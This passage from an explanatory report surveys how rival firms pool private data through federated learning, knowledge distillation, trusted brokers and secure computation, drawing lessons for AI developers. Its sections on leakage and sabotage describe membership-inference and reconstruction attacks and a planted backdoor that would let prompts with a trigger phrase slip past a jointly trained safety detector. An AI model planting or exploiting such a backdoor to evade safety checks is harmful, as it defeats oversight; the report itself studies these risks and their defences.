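That comparison is unfair to MELLODDY. Its companies measured their gains against models they had already trained on their own private data. The OpenFold3 figures start from a public model trained on no private data, so they combine the benefit of using a company's own structures with the further benefit of using its rivals'. The lead over the strongest public model tested, which was not OpenFold3, was 10 or 11 percentage points on each measure.

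Apheris reports that the joint model beat every model trained on a single company's structures, but its summary does not give the margin. A company would want to know that margin before deciding whether to join. Without it, the results are good evidence that private structures are valuable but weaker evidence that companies need to pool them.

The test structures came from the same five companies as the training data, so accuracy may be lower on proteins that none of them has studied. Apheris also has a commercial interest in the result.

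Some of the same improvement may be possible without rivals' data. In February 2026, Scientific American covered a drug-design system from Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind. Isomorphic reported that its system outperformed Boltz-2, a widely used public model, at predicting how strongly molecules bind. AlQuraishi was impressed by the system's results on molecules very unlike its training data, and thought Isomorphic "must've done something pretty novel". One of the developers of Boltz-2 doubted that private data had been essential.

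Outsiders may not benefit from the federated model. Amsen wrote in April 2026 that the companies' training would improve the public tool for everyone, but Apheris says that a model's weights belong to the companies that helped train it.

### What the next projects changed

The companies were satisfied enough to continue. AbbVie, Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have joined AstraZeneca in a second project, AISB Bind, which is still in progress. It will train a model to predict how tightly a small molecule binds to its target, using structures, measurements of binding strength and results from quick screening tests. Measurements of binding strength depend on the experiment, which is one reason MELLODDY gave each company a private head. The OpenFold3 project largely avoided this difficulty because a structure is the same kind of object at every company.

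Eli Lilly's TuneLab puts a drug company at the centre instead of a neutral operator. Lilly owns the models it trains on other firms' data and decides who may use them. Amsen reports that more than 600 companies applied when TuneLab opened in 2025, and that Lilly had accepted only about 50 by the following April, after interviews about the rigour of their science. The first models predict how the body handles a compound and whether a drug candidate is practical to manufacture. A single owner can set the data standard without negotiating with nine equals, but TuneLab's users have to rely on a much larger competitor.

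The FAITE Consortium (2025) announced its five-company pilot on biologics (antibodies and similar drugs) in November 2025. The companies include Amgen, which also took part in MELLODDY. Marti Head of Amgen told Amsen that companies often produce data on biologics under different conditions and in different formats, so models trained on one company's data may work badly elsewhere. FAITE also plans to use active learning, in which a model helps choose the next experiments. This could help the companies fill gaps in their data, which federated training on old results cannot do.

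### Generating new data in the open

Ola Engkvist, the AstraZeneca chemist who suggested producing new data together and publishing them, told Amsen that the bottleneck is the diversity of the data. Companies' archives mostly cover molecules relevant to well-known diseases, but models also need to learn from unfamiliar molecules and failed experiments. If all ten archives lack the same data, joint training does not fill that gap.

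AstraZeneca has joined Ligand-AI, an open-data project led by the drug company Pfizer and the Structural Genomics Consortium. Its members are measuring how proteins interact with billions of small molecules, specifically to train AI models. Anyone will be able to use the results, and developers will be able to run their models inside the project's database without downloading it.

OpenBind, a British project, takes a similar approach to protein structures. Diamond Light Source, a particle accelerator laboratory, uses X-rays to find where small molecules sit on proteins, and the project also measures how strongly the molecules bind. The University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026) announced the first results in May. The organisers hope other laboratories will join and help them eventually solve half a million structures.

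Open projects have a long way to go to match the data that drug companies already hold. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes an August release of 717 structures. Five companies already had 20,167 in their archives. Federated learning can put decades of past experiments to use within weeks, whereas an open project has to pay for every new measurement and wait for it.

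Anyone can use open data to check a model. OpenBind released its own model, OpenBind-0, and Colbert reports how it and several competitors did on the new structures. The researchers counted a success if at least one of a model's 25 best predictions was correct. OpenBind-0 succeeded on 92.2% of the structures of an enzyme from one virus, but on only 7.7% for the enzyme that copies the dengue virus's genetic material and 6.7% for the Zika virus's equivalent. On a fourth enzyme, FatA, it succeeded on 28.2%, almost twice the 14.5% for the version of OpenFold3 that the five companies had started from, but another public model, Protenix, reached 39.4%.

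These results support Engkvist's point about diversity. The models often failed on the dengue and Zika enzymes because they predicted the wrong location or shape for the binding site. Both enzymes are flexible and unlike most of the training data. The results also suggest that more data will not solve everything. When the researchers trained models further on structures of the target itself, some improved and others did not. On a separate set of test structures, the developers raised OpenBind-0's success rate from 48% to 61% without new data, by steering the model towards physically plausible shapes while it generated predictions.

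AI developers have a similar choice. They could find ways to pool the secret records they already have, or write new safety tests together and publish the results. Secrecy is less of an obstacle to joint testing, because the developers can choose to study things they are willing to disclose. However, joint testing would not reveal what is already in their private files.

The drug companies can take more than one approach. AstraZeneca, for example, belongs to both AISB Bind and Ligand-AI. OpenBind and the federated project built on the same public model, OpenFold3, so the companies can test OpenBind's improvements on their private structures.

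## What can still leak from shared training?

Keeping data at home does not keep them secret. A model learns by adjusting its numbers to fit its training records, so an update carries traces of the records behind it, and a finished model carries traces of thousands of updates. An attacker can exploit these traces in three ways:

- Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in the training data.
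- Reconstruction recovers the records themselves, in whole or in part.
- Property inference reveals something about the data as a whole, such as how much of a company's collection concerns one disease.

MELLODDY's risk study concentrated on membership inference, an attack that tries to determine only whether a particular compound was in the training data. Pejó and colleagues reasoned that if even this fails, attacks that extract more will probably fail too. But a company that learns that a rival has tested a certain compound may work out which drug the rival is developing, so the study gave this risk its highest severity rating.

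### What an update reveals about a molecule

Pejó and colleagues ran their attacks on public data from ChEMBL, which they divided among ten simulated companies. The smallest had 256 samples and the largest 68,359. The trunk had one layer of 40 units.

Their most successful attack needs no machine learning. The average molecule in ChEMBL fills fewer than 70 of a fingerprint's 32,000 positions. Let w_ij be the trunk weight that connects position i to unit j. For one molecule, the gradient for that weight is

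∂L/∂w_ij = x_i g_j

Here x_i is the molecule's value at position i, which is one or zero, and g_j measures how much unit j affects the loss L. If x_i is zero, so is the gradient. The nonzero gradients therefore show which positions have a value of one in at least one of the batch's molecules.

To test a suspected compound, the attacker calculates its fingerprint and looks up the positions it fills. If the update is zero at any of them, the compound was almost certainly not in the batch. If most weights at each of those positions have nonzero gradients, it probably was.

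The attack was right 82% of the time in a test where guessing would be right 50% of the time. It never missed a compound that was in the batch, but it raised a false alarm for about a third of the batches without the compound. Most compounds that a rival might suspect would be absent from any given batch, so a single alarm would mean little. An attacker can learn more by repeating the test over many rounds.

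Oldenhof and colleagues, citing Pejó's study, put the accuracy above 90% when the attacker has a single company's update. The study's 82% is for the ten companies' combined batches. A higher figure is plausible for a single company's update because it mixes fewer compounds, but the only figure above 90% in the study is an estimated 93% chance that at least one of two different attacks would succeed.

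### Someone used this compound, but who?

Secure aggregation hid each company's own update, but all ten companies could read the sum. A company could therefore run the attack on the sum. It might learn that one of its partners had used a particular compound, but not which partner.

This protection is stronger with more partners, because each company can subtract its own update from the total. In a group of ten, that leaves the sum of the other nine updates, but in a group of two, it leaves the rival's exact update. Companies that collude can subtract all of their updates together. Six AI developers would therefore each have less protection than the ten companies in MELLODDY did.

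A change in membership can also expose a firm's update. In the earlier example, three firms had updates of 5, −2 and 4, which add up to 7. If firm C drops out and the others send the same updates again, the total is 3. Subtracting 3 from 7 gives C's update, 4.

Because real updates change in every round, an attacker needs a statistical comparison rather than simple subtraction. Pejó and colleagues simulated 30 passes through the data with every company taking part, then 30 more after one had left. They tested each pass for a compound belonging to the departing company. The attack detected it in 26 of the first 30 passes and in none of the last 30. If the departure had made no difference, the probability of such a split would have been about 4 in 10 trillion. A company that joins late is exposed in the same way, because its compounds become detectable when it arrives.

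As a remedy, Oldenhof and colleagues propose a contract that lets companies join or leave only in groups. If C and D leave together, the others can work out only the sum of their updates. They may learn that one of the two had a certain compound, but not which one. A larger group protects each member better, as long as no member helps the companies that remain. If D tells them its own update, they can work out C's.

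The software also has to halt when any company is missing, as MELLODDY's did, because a contract cannot prevent a computer from crashing or an attacker from forcing a company offline.

### What the finished model reveals

An attacker can also study the joint trunk after training is over. Pejó and colleagues built an imitation of the trunk and recorded how its output differed between compounds it had trained on and compounds it had not. They then looked for the same differences in the real trunk, and were right about whether a compound had been used in training 62% of the time. The attack requires data similar to the partners' own, which a drug company has but the operator of the server probably does not.

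A model's predictions alone can reveal some of the molecules it was trained on. Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy* by attacking non-federated models using only their output scores. One model predicted whether a molecule can pass from the blood into the brain. The researchers identified 23 of its 859 training molecules with no false alarms, whereas guessing would have found about two. A combination of two attacks found 53.

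Of the 23 molecules, 21 belonged to the less common class, those that do not get through. Krüger and colleagues found the same pattern in their other unbalanced data sets, and they note that the rare class is often the most valuable in drug discovery. A model has few similar examples to learn from when a case is rare, so it tends to memorise the case. Serious AI incidents are also rare, so a model trained on them could memorise them too.

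Models trained on more data leaked less, which should have helped MELLODDY with its 20 million compounds. But its use of fingerprints was a disadvantage, because models that represented each molecule as a network of atoms and bonds leaked about two-thirds less than the others. On the two largest data sets, attacks on those models did no better than guessing.

### Why the companies rejected differential privacy

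Differential privacy would limit leaks from both updates and finished models. It is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation releases. A training method M meets the limit if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, a result that has a 10% chance without a particular compound in the data has at most about an 11% chance with it, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether the compound was included. To enforce the limit, the partners would cap the size of the gradients and add random noise to them.

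Pejó and colleagues tested differential privacy on 295,750 compounds in a single database, an easier setting than federated training. Adding enough noise to reduce ε to 7.3 made the model useless, and even that is a loose limit, since e^7.3 is about 1,480. With a tenth of the noise, the model still worked and generalised slightly better, but ε was 184,365, which provides no practical privacy guarantee.

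Oldenhof and colleagues considered the loss of accuracy from differential privacy unacceptable. Joint training closed only about 4% of the gap to a perfect score, so a modest loss could have cancelled the gain. The real loss might have been smaller, because differential privacy usually reduces accuracy less on larger data sets, and MELLODDY had almost 70 times as many compounds as the test. But the test protected only single compounds. Hiding a company's entire contribution takes more noise, and Pejó and colleagues knew of no other proven defence against comparing totals before and after a company leaves.

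They found that less demanding measures could stop their own attacks. Larger batches helped because each compound then has less influence on the update. Randomly ignoring part of the input during training also helped. Setting all the small changes in an update to zero worked best, since a change that comes from one compound alone tends to be small. The table gives the accuracy of the model and of the two attacks, where an attack accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

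| Protection | Model | Attack on updates | Attack on trunk output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 82.4% | 62.0% |
| Set small changes to zero | 73.4% | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Send a random fifth of the positions | 54.3% | 50.0% | 60.4% |

The last row resembles MELLODDY's shortcut of sending only part of each update. In this small simulation, doing so reduced accuracy far more than Oldenhof and colleagues had assumed. None of these measures is guaranteed to work, and a better attack might defeat them.

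### Would a partner sabotage the model?

An honest-but-curious partner could carry out all these attacks. The MELLODDY risk analysis left out deliberate sabotage because, as Oldenhof and colleagues explain, a company that manipulates its training data can lose more accuracy than its partners do.

This argument is reasonable for crude sabotage, but it doesn't cover a company that cares more about harming its rivals than about the model. It is also weak for backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a secret trigger. In a *SafeLM* (2026) experiment where the server simply averaged the updates, a planted backdoor worked 91.3% of the time, yet the model was still right on 98.2% of ordinary inputs. The saboteur therefore keeps a good model and knows which trigger to avoid. If AI developers jointly trained a detector for dangerous prompts, a backdoor could let through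 any prompt containing a chosen phrase.

The usual defence is to inspect the updates and discard the odd ones or limit their influence. Suppose four companies send 5, 6, 5 and 60 for the same weight. The average is 19, but the median is 5.5, so using the median largely removes the effect of the 60. A filter of this kind cut the backdoor's success rate in *SafeLM* to 6.8%. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) describes another defence, which detects malicious updates by the characteristic way they change a language model.

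Secure aggregation rules out both defences, because the masks that protect honest companies' secrets also hide a saboteur's update. The server can recover only the total of 76, which four honest updates of 19 would also give.

Each company can still test the joint model on its own data. That would reveal a general loss of quality, but not a trigger the company has never seen, nor who planted it. MELLODDY's code audits made it harder to run altered software, but they could not show whether a company's data were genuine. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a guide to data protection, notes that nobody in a federated project can compare the partners' data directly, so data quality is harder to check than in a central database.

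Hidden updates also make it hard to measure how much each company contributed. Oldenhof and colleagues point out that this matters if the partners sell the model and have to divide the proceeds. Each company could calculate a score for its own contribution, but the others would need a way to verify it.

The server's operator could also cheat. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) points out that ordinary secure aggregation does not stop a server from altering the model it sends back. Stronger protocols let participants check the result, but they still require a lot of computation for models with billions of weights.

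### Language models trained on private text

AI developers would mostly share text, such as prompts and incident reports. Researchers could long recover only rough versions of short passages from model updates. *DAGER* (2024) describes the first method that recovers whole batches exactly, up to 128 texts at a time, from a language model's updates. The server can use it while following the normal training procedure.

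Researchers disagree about how much this threatens real projects. In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed reconstruction attacks and judged them "notably constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". The attacks they tested worked only early in training and became much harder when participants took many training steps before sending an update. But most of that evidence comes from images, and later attacks on text have been more successful.

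In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that uses one update from a participant to infer whether that participant trained on a given text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attack scored 1 on two collections of short sentences for all four language models they tried. On film reviews, which are much longer, the scores fell to between 0.73 and 0.87. Very large batches also weakened the attack, though for some fine-tuning methods the score stayed above 0.95 even with 1,024 texts in a batch.

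Noise was again a poor remedy, because adding enough to stop the attack reduced one model's accuracy from 91% to between 51% and 56%. Deng and colleagues did not test secure aggregation, which they considered too demanding for participants with limited computing power. That objection is weaker for frontier AI developers, since ten drug companies managed to use secure aggregation. Even then, some information can leak. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, the summed updates revealed enough about the overall character of the data to help a dishonest server poison the model.

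A dishonest server can also alter the starting model so that participants' training data can be recovered from their updates, as Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) did in *MineGrad*. Participants can defend themselves by examining the model before they train it. *Hear No Evil* (2025) describes a statistical check for such tampering and argues that, with such checks in place, these attacks are not a serious threat in practice.

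Leakage from the finished language model is harder to assess. In *Simple Yet Effective*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated five institutions that jointly fine-tuned models on Chinese legal documents. One institution then prompted the joint model with phrases from its own files to try to extract personal details from another's. It recovered up to 56.6% of 8,870 names, addresses, birthdays and other details after about 45 million queries.

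That figure greatly overstates what the joint training leaked. In one comparison, the fine-tuned model produced 682 details that the original model had not, but the original produced 518 that the fine-tuned one did not. For another model, the two numbers were 407 and 405. Replacing the personal details in the training files with asterisks only reduced the number recovered from 2,034 to 2,017. Hu and colleagues attributed this to details that the models had already seen elsewhere and to some that the masking had missed. Some of the recovered details may also have been lucky guesses, since many were short.

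In *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models*, Udsa, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) found much less leakage. They prompted a joint model with the opening of one participant's text and checked whether its continuation was close to another participant's text. This happened for 0.05% to 1.4% of the prompts when the model wrote summaries, dialogue or answers. Federated training did not clearly reduce memorisation compared with training on one central database.

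For AI developers, the risk depends partly on the kind of text they use. Membership inference requires the exact wording. A rival is unlikely to guess the wording of an internal incident report, but prompts that defeat safeguards often circulate online, so a rival could test whether another developer had collected a particular one. Reconstruction doesn't require knowing the wording, so it could expose incident reports as well as prompts. Customer prompts may also contain personal data, and the European Union guide warns against assuming that updates or finished models are anonymous.

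The amount of training text matters too. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that fine-tuned models are much more vulnerable to membership inference than models trained on vast amounts of web text, because developers fine-tune on small data sets and often repeat them several times. A collection of serious incidents would be small and its records unusual.

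Developers could reduce the risk by limiting what the joint model can produce. Udsa and colleagues found no memorised text when their model only sorted texts into categories, although this was partly because its answers were too short for their test to count. A detector that labels prompts as dangerous or harmless would likewise give answers too short to repeat another company's incident report. It might still reveal that a certain prompt was in its training data, as the drug models did with molecules.

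## How have rivals pooled records of harm and failure?

MELLODDY's data came mostly from the search for new medicines, where drug companies compete hardest. They compete less over safety, and Sanz, Pognan and colleagues argue in *eTRANSAFE* that this makes joint toxicity projects more feasible. Some of those projects used much simpler methods than MELLODDY's. Airlines, banks and employers have also pooled records that they would not show to one another.

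### Private models that label public molecules

Lhasa Limited, a British charity that makes software for toxicologists, runs Effiris, the toxicology system mentioned earlier. Effiris predicts the results of safety-panel tests, such as whether a compound blocks hERG, a channel in heart cells that helps control the heartbeat.

Effiris uses a teacher-student method, also called knowledge distillation. The companies do not send updates to a joint model. Models trained on their private data, the teachers, make predictions about public molecules, and a new model, the student, learns from those predictions. Hanser, Johnston and colleagues (2023), in *From Private Data to Shared Knowledge*, tried this for hERG with eight large drug companies, each of which had between 3,000 and 70,000 results:

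1. Lhasa took a million random molecules from PubChem, a public database, and removed close relatives, which left 350,000.
2. It built one teacher from each company's private results.
3. Every teacher predicted whether each of the 350,000 public molecules blocks hERG.
4. Lhasa merged the eight predictions for each molecule into one label.
5. It kept the 22,000 most confident labels, half of them positive and half negative, and trained the student on those.

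The merged label is a weighted average:

L = Σ R_i L_i / Σ R_i

L_i is teacher i's predicted probability, and R_i is its reliability, which is higher if the molecule resembles those in the teacher's training data. Suppose three teachers give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, with reliabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1. The label is 0.92 / 1.2, or about 0.77, compared with a plain average of 0.57, because the most reliable teacher has the most weight.

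On a benchmark of about 4,500 public molecules, the student did better than all of its teachers. Leaving out any single teacher made little difference, and the benefit of adding more began to level off after four. However, the benchmark probably suited the student, which had trained on public molecules, while the teachers had trained on company ones. In a similar project on how widely a drug spreads through a rat's body, Guha and colleagues used predictions from 11 companies for about 133,000 public compounds. Their student's error was 0.51, while the teachers' errors ranged from 0.47 to 0.61, so at least one company already had a better model.

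Effiris has also failed for some proteins. Lhasa Limited's *Using privacy-preserving federated learning to enable pre-competitive cross-industry knowledge sharing* gives results for eight target proteins, scored by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Lhasa counted knowledge as transferred if a student model trained only on the merged labels scored above 0.2, which happened for six of the eight targets. The other two failed mainly because all the members' private data had the same strong bias, which pooling could not correct. For the six successful targets, adding the merged labels to a company's own data and public data raised the average score from 0.50 to 0.54. The share of compounds for which the models could give usable predictions rose from 50% to 71%.

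### Roche's test of Effiris

The Swiss drug company Roche took part in a later trial with six other companies and published its own assessment, *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*. Roche chose five targets and trained models on compounds it had tested before 2020. It then checked the models' predictions for compounds tested from 2020 onwards, since chemists use such models on molecules newer than the training data.

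The merged labels widened the applicability domain for all five targets, but they seldom made predictions more accurate. Roche's own models were the best for hERG and GABA-A, a brain receptor. For GABA-A, they scored 0.68, while the best Effiris model scored 0.60. Effiris models were the best for two other targets, but only after further training on Roche's data, and they scored just 0.56 and 0.29. The results for the fifth target were close.

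Each set of models had an advantage in the comparison. Roche scored Effiris only on compounds inside its applicability domain, while Roche's own models had to make a prediction for every compound. Roche had tuned its own models' settings, but the trial's rules did not allow anyone to tune those of the Effiris models.

Roche's scientists point out that the student model learns from its teachers' predictions, so it can inherit their mistakes. The public molecules also overlapped little with Roche's. The scientists expect small and medium-sized companies to benefit more because they have fewer results of their own. Lhasa Limited's *Advancing Drug Discovery Through Federated Learning* says the next phase of research will look at how partners can apply the shared knowledge to their own kinds of molecules.

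Sabnis and Delaunois (2025), two scientists at the participating company UCB, write in their post *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation* that the method "ensures complete privacy". In its more careful assessment, Roche allows for a small risk of leakage but argues that anything an attacker traced back would concern only public compounds.

Even that may be too optimistic. *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation* (2025) examines related systems in which participants label public data over many rounds. Their models memorise some private records, and the labels then leak information about them. Effiris members see only the merged labels, which should make an attack harder, but Lhasa receives each company's labels separately, so the companies still have to trust it.

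### Sharing the studies themselves

Animal studies are far scarcer than assay results. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that federated learning cannot compensate when a whole industry has too few observations. But a toxicologist can learn a lot from reading a single study, so drug companies shared the studies directly in two successive European projects.

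The first, eTOX, ran from 2010 to 2017 and collected summary data from 8,196 toxicity studies. Its successor, eTRANSAFE, ran until 2023 with 13 companies and collected results for individual animals. Most of the new data came from repeated-dose studies, in which researchers give animals a drug repeatedly and then examine their organs. Sanz and colleagues count almost 10,000 such studies available nowhere else, and a later paper by some of the partners puts the total at over 10,000.

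Since December 2016, the American drug regulator has required companies to submit animal data in a standard format called SEND. This made data preparation easier for eTRANSAFE, whose members adopted SEND and did not have to invent a format, as the MELLODDY companies had. Older studies still had to be converted, and many existed only as scanned reports.

Lhasa held the database as an "honest broker", a neutral operator that shares each donor's data only as that donor wishes, and the data remained the donors' property. Sarntivijai, Blomberg and colleagues (2022), in *eTRANSAFE*, recommend that senior managers sign one common legal agreement in advance, because separate approval for every donation is slow. They also think companies will trust a broker more readily if it is a non-profit.

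Even with a broker, the companies' lawyers were cautious. Pognan, Steger-Hartmann and colleagues (2021) report in *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* that halfway through the project, other members could not see 91% of the donated data. The partners therefore worked on a form of partial sharing in which members would see everything that happened to the animals, but not the compound's name, structure or target protein, the disease it was meant to treat, or the company that made it.

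A study without a compound may seem useless, but Pognan and colleagues describe several uses for it:

- A toxicologist who sees a rare kind of damage can ask the owner, through the project, for more details in confidence.
- Researchers can compare how often a certain injury occurs in rats, dogs and monkeys.
- Every study includes untreated animals, and the records of those animals reveal nothing about the drug.

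The last of these led to the project's most concrete proposal, which is for companies to pool their records of untreated animals so that a new study could use some of those records instead of a live control group. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 5* estimates that this could help replace up to 25% of the animals now used in toxicity studies.

Partial sharing also lets a company deposit a study early and release the rest once the drug has reached the market or the company has abandoned it. Pognan and colleagues prefer this to collecting the data only after they are no longer sensitive.

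The pooled data have answered some specific questions. For example, toxicologists used them to compare animal and human skin reactions to four cancer drugs of the same class, and found that rats were a better warning than monkeys, which were less sensitive. CORDIS reports that most of the participating companies now use the project's tools. According to eTRANSAFE, the software company Instem took over the main platform. None of this shows whether the companies have avoided harmful drugs as a result.

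### Exchanging finished models

Four of the partners, BASF, Merck KGaA, Novartis and Sanofi, later tried sharing models instead of data. *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models* describes the trial. The companies chose the Ames test, which uses bacteria to check whether a compound causes mutations. Regulators require the test and laboratories follow a standard procedure, so the companies' results were comparable and they could agree on the test without revealing secret research targets.

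Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona sent the companies a small starting model built from 206 public compounds. Each company retrained it once on its own results and exported the new model as readable text files. The files contained the model's coefficients and the mean and standard deviation of each fingerprint position it used. The university then combined the four models by vote. The companies did not need a joint computing platform, and they could read every line of a file before sending it.

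The table shows how the models did on 2,442 published compounds that none of the companies had used for training. Under the majority rule, at least three of the four models had to predict that a compound causes mutations.

| Model | Mutagenic compounds caught | Harmless compounds cleared | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 73% | 74% | 0.47 |
| Company B | 79% | 47% | 0.27 |
| Company C | 36% | 87% | 0.27 |
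| Company D | 64% | 72% | 0.36 |
| Majority vote | 70% | 81% | 0.51 |
| One positive prediction is enough | 94% | 36% | 0.36 |

Company A gained least from the majority vote. It had contributed the most data, with 6,894 compounds after balancing, compared with roughly 1,000 to 1,200 for each of the others. The most sensitive rule catches nearly every mutagenic compound but also wrongly flags 64% of the harmless ones. It could still suit an early screen if the company can test the flagged compounds in the laboratory.

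The companies also tested their rivals' models on internal compounds, leaving out their own models. The majority vote of the rivals' models scored only between 0.15 and 0.33. For Company A, it caught 49% of the mutagenic compounds. Those models had evidently learned little about some of A's chemistry, and A was already the partner with the least to gain from them.

The paper's claim that the method guarantees confidentiality "beyond any doubt" is too strong. The mean for a fingerprint position is the share of a company's training compounds that fill it, so the file reveals some facts about the whole collection. Krüger and colleagues' attacks on finished drug models, described earlier, are another reason for doubt. But the four companies were comfortable enough to post their models in a public repository.

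Full federated training might give better results for such tests. In *Federation of toxicological data resources for in silico New Approach Methodologies (NAMs)* (2025), federated models for mutagenicity and skin sensitisation performed about as well as centrally trained ones, but the partners were simulated rather than actual rivals.

### Airlines and their near misses

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain on its way to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn TWA's.

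The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, opened a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts written accounts from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. Analysts read them and may telephone the reporter with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details and send back the slip identifying the reporter.

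People who report also get some protection from penalties. FAA rules bar the agency from using these reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it will normally waive the penalty for a pilot who broke the rule unintentionally and sent NASA a report within ten days. The returned slip proves that the pilot reported in time.

NASA has received more than two million reports through its aviation safety reporting scheme. It publishes many of them, without names, in a searchable database and sends out alerts about urgent hazards. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't be used to measure how common a problem is. It may rise simply because more pilots have heard of the scheme.

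Airlines pool much more data through a second programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. Two voluntary airline programmes supply most of the private data. One collects measurements that aircraft record automatically on routine flights, and the other collects employees' reports of their own mistakes. ASIAS combines these with FAA records, manufacturers' data and public sources.

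MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the American government, operates the system. *FAA ASIAS System Report* (2013), an audit by a government inspector general, calls MITRE a "trusted data steward". MITRE keeps each airline's data confidential, calculates the combined results, and may use the data only as the programme's executive board directs. According to the FAA (2020), the founders began by agreeing on rules for governance and removing identities.

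The first version of ASIAS partly resembled federated learning. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes how analysts could query de-identified data on many private servers and combine the answers with government records. They were looking for patterns and did not need to train a model.

Pooling helps because a warning sign may be too rare for one airline to notice. Suppose a ground-proximity alarm sounds on a certain approach twice a year at each of 20 airlines. Each airline sees only two alarms, but together they have 40 in the same place, which is a good reason to examine the approach. An airline can also compare its own alarm rate with the industry's without learning any rival's rate.

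ASIAS began with a few carriers. By April 2019 it had 47 airlines, 88 business aircraft operators, 12 universities, five manufacturers and two maintenance companies, according to NBAA (2019), the American business aviation association. MITRE has since added helicopter operators. The programme's founders could start with willing companies and let others join later, which MELLODDY's cryptography would have made risky.

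Evidence of the benefits is thinner. Aviation Week's *What ASIAS Has Wrought* counts 19 safety enhancements that came out of the programme. It is hard to say how many accidents these changes to practice prevented, since flying was becoming safer for other reasons too.

NBAA describes confidentiality and non-punitive reporting as founding values of ASIAS. The law supports both, and the government is still adding to it. *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA issued a new order in October 2026 to protect certain safety information that industry groups share voluntarily. This protection also limits what the regulator can see. The 2013 audit found that the FAA's own inspectors, who check the airlines, had only limited access to ASIAS. SAFE, a proposal for AI developers modeled on aviation, would face the same choice between keeping reports confidential and giving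 inspectors access to them.

### Banks looking for fraud

A bank sees only its own part of a fraud. Criminals may take money from a customer at one bank, send it to an account at a second and withdraw it from a third, and each step can look normal alone. Banks already exchange some confirmed cases through trusted bodies. In Britain, for example, members of the non-profit Cifas record fraud in a common database and search it when they receive applications. Privacy law and customer confidentiality make it much harder to pool records of ordinary payments, which a model needs in order to learn what fraud looks like.

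Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks worldwide, has tested federated learning to detect fraud. In September 2025 it announced the results of experiments with 13 banks. A jointly trained model was twice as good at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data. In a separate experiment, banks used privacy technology to check one another's information about suspicious accounts in real time.

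The training data was 10 million artificial transactions. Developers of artificial data decide what fraud looks like, but real criminals change their methods once banks start to catch them. "Twice as good" could also mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. A bank would also need to know the number of false alarms, because staff have to investigate each one and customers dislike having payments blocked.

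Other trials have also been limited to artificial data. In 2023 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported that pooled analysis could find up to three times as many money-laundering schemes as banks could find alone. A prize competition run by the American and British governments used artificial Swift data. Its technical problem was harder than MELLODDY's, because participants had to match Swift's record of each payment with the banks' information about the accounts involved. The MELLODDY companies each had the same kind of information about different compounds.

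### A pay gap calculated from secret payrolls

Employers in Boston have used cryptography on real payroll data. The Boston Women's Workforce Council, a partnership between the city and local employers, wanted to measure the gap between men's and women's pay. Employers did not want to give their payrolls to any outside body, and rivals that share wage data with one another risk breaking antitrust law.

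Computer scientists at Boston University built a website that used secure multi-party computation. An employer entered the number of men and women in each type of job and their total pay. The employer's browser added a random number to each figure, then sent the results to the university and the random numbers, encrypted, to the council.

Suppose three employers pay the women in one type of job $2 million, $3 million and $4 million, and add masks of 50, 20 and 70 to those figures, in millions. The university receives 52, 23 and 74, which add up to 149. The council adds up the masks and gets 140. The difference is 9, so the women earn $9 million in total. If the same method shows that there are 90 of them, their average pay is $100,000. The university and the council could work out one employer's payroll only by combining what they hold.

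Boston's employers could send their figures whenever they liked, whereas the MELLODDY companies had to be online together. This was possible because the council had all the masks and could subtract them at the end. However, this arrangement requires employers to trust the two organisations not to collude.

The website masked employers' numbers, so if one employer typed an extra zero, the total would be wrong and no one could trace the error. It therefore checked for likely mistakes before masking the numbers, but it could not detect a false figure that looked plausible.

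In 2016, 69 employers supplied data on about 112,600 workers, and women earned 77 cents for every dollar that men earned. The next year, 114 employers supplied data on about 167,000 workers, and the figure was 76 cents. These are averages over all jobs, so they do not show how much of the gap comes from unequal pay for the same work. The one-cent drop may reflect the new employers rather than a change in pay. The rise in participation suggests that employers found the method acceptable.

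### Which cases needed cryptography?

The schemes differ most in who is able to read a single member's contribution.

| Scheme | Who can read one member's contribution | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Effiris | Lhasa, but only as labels for public molecules | Trusted operator |
| eTRANSAFE | Lhasa, and other members if the owner agrees | Trusted operator and contracts |
| Ames test models | Anyone, but only as a finished model | Data stay at home |
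| NASA reports | NASA's analysts, then the public without names | Trusted operator and law |
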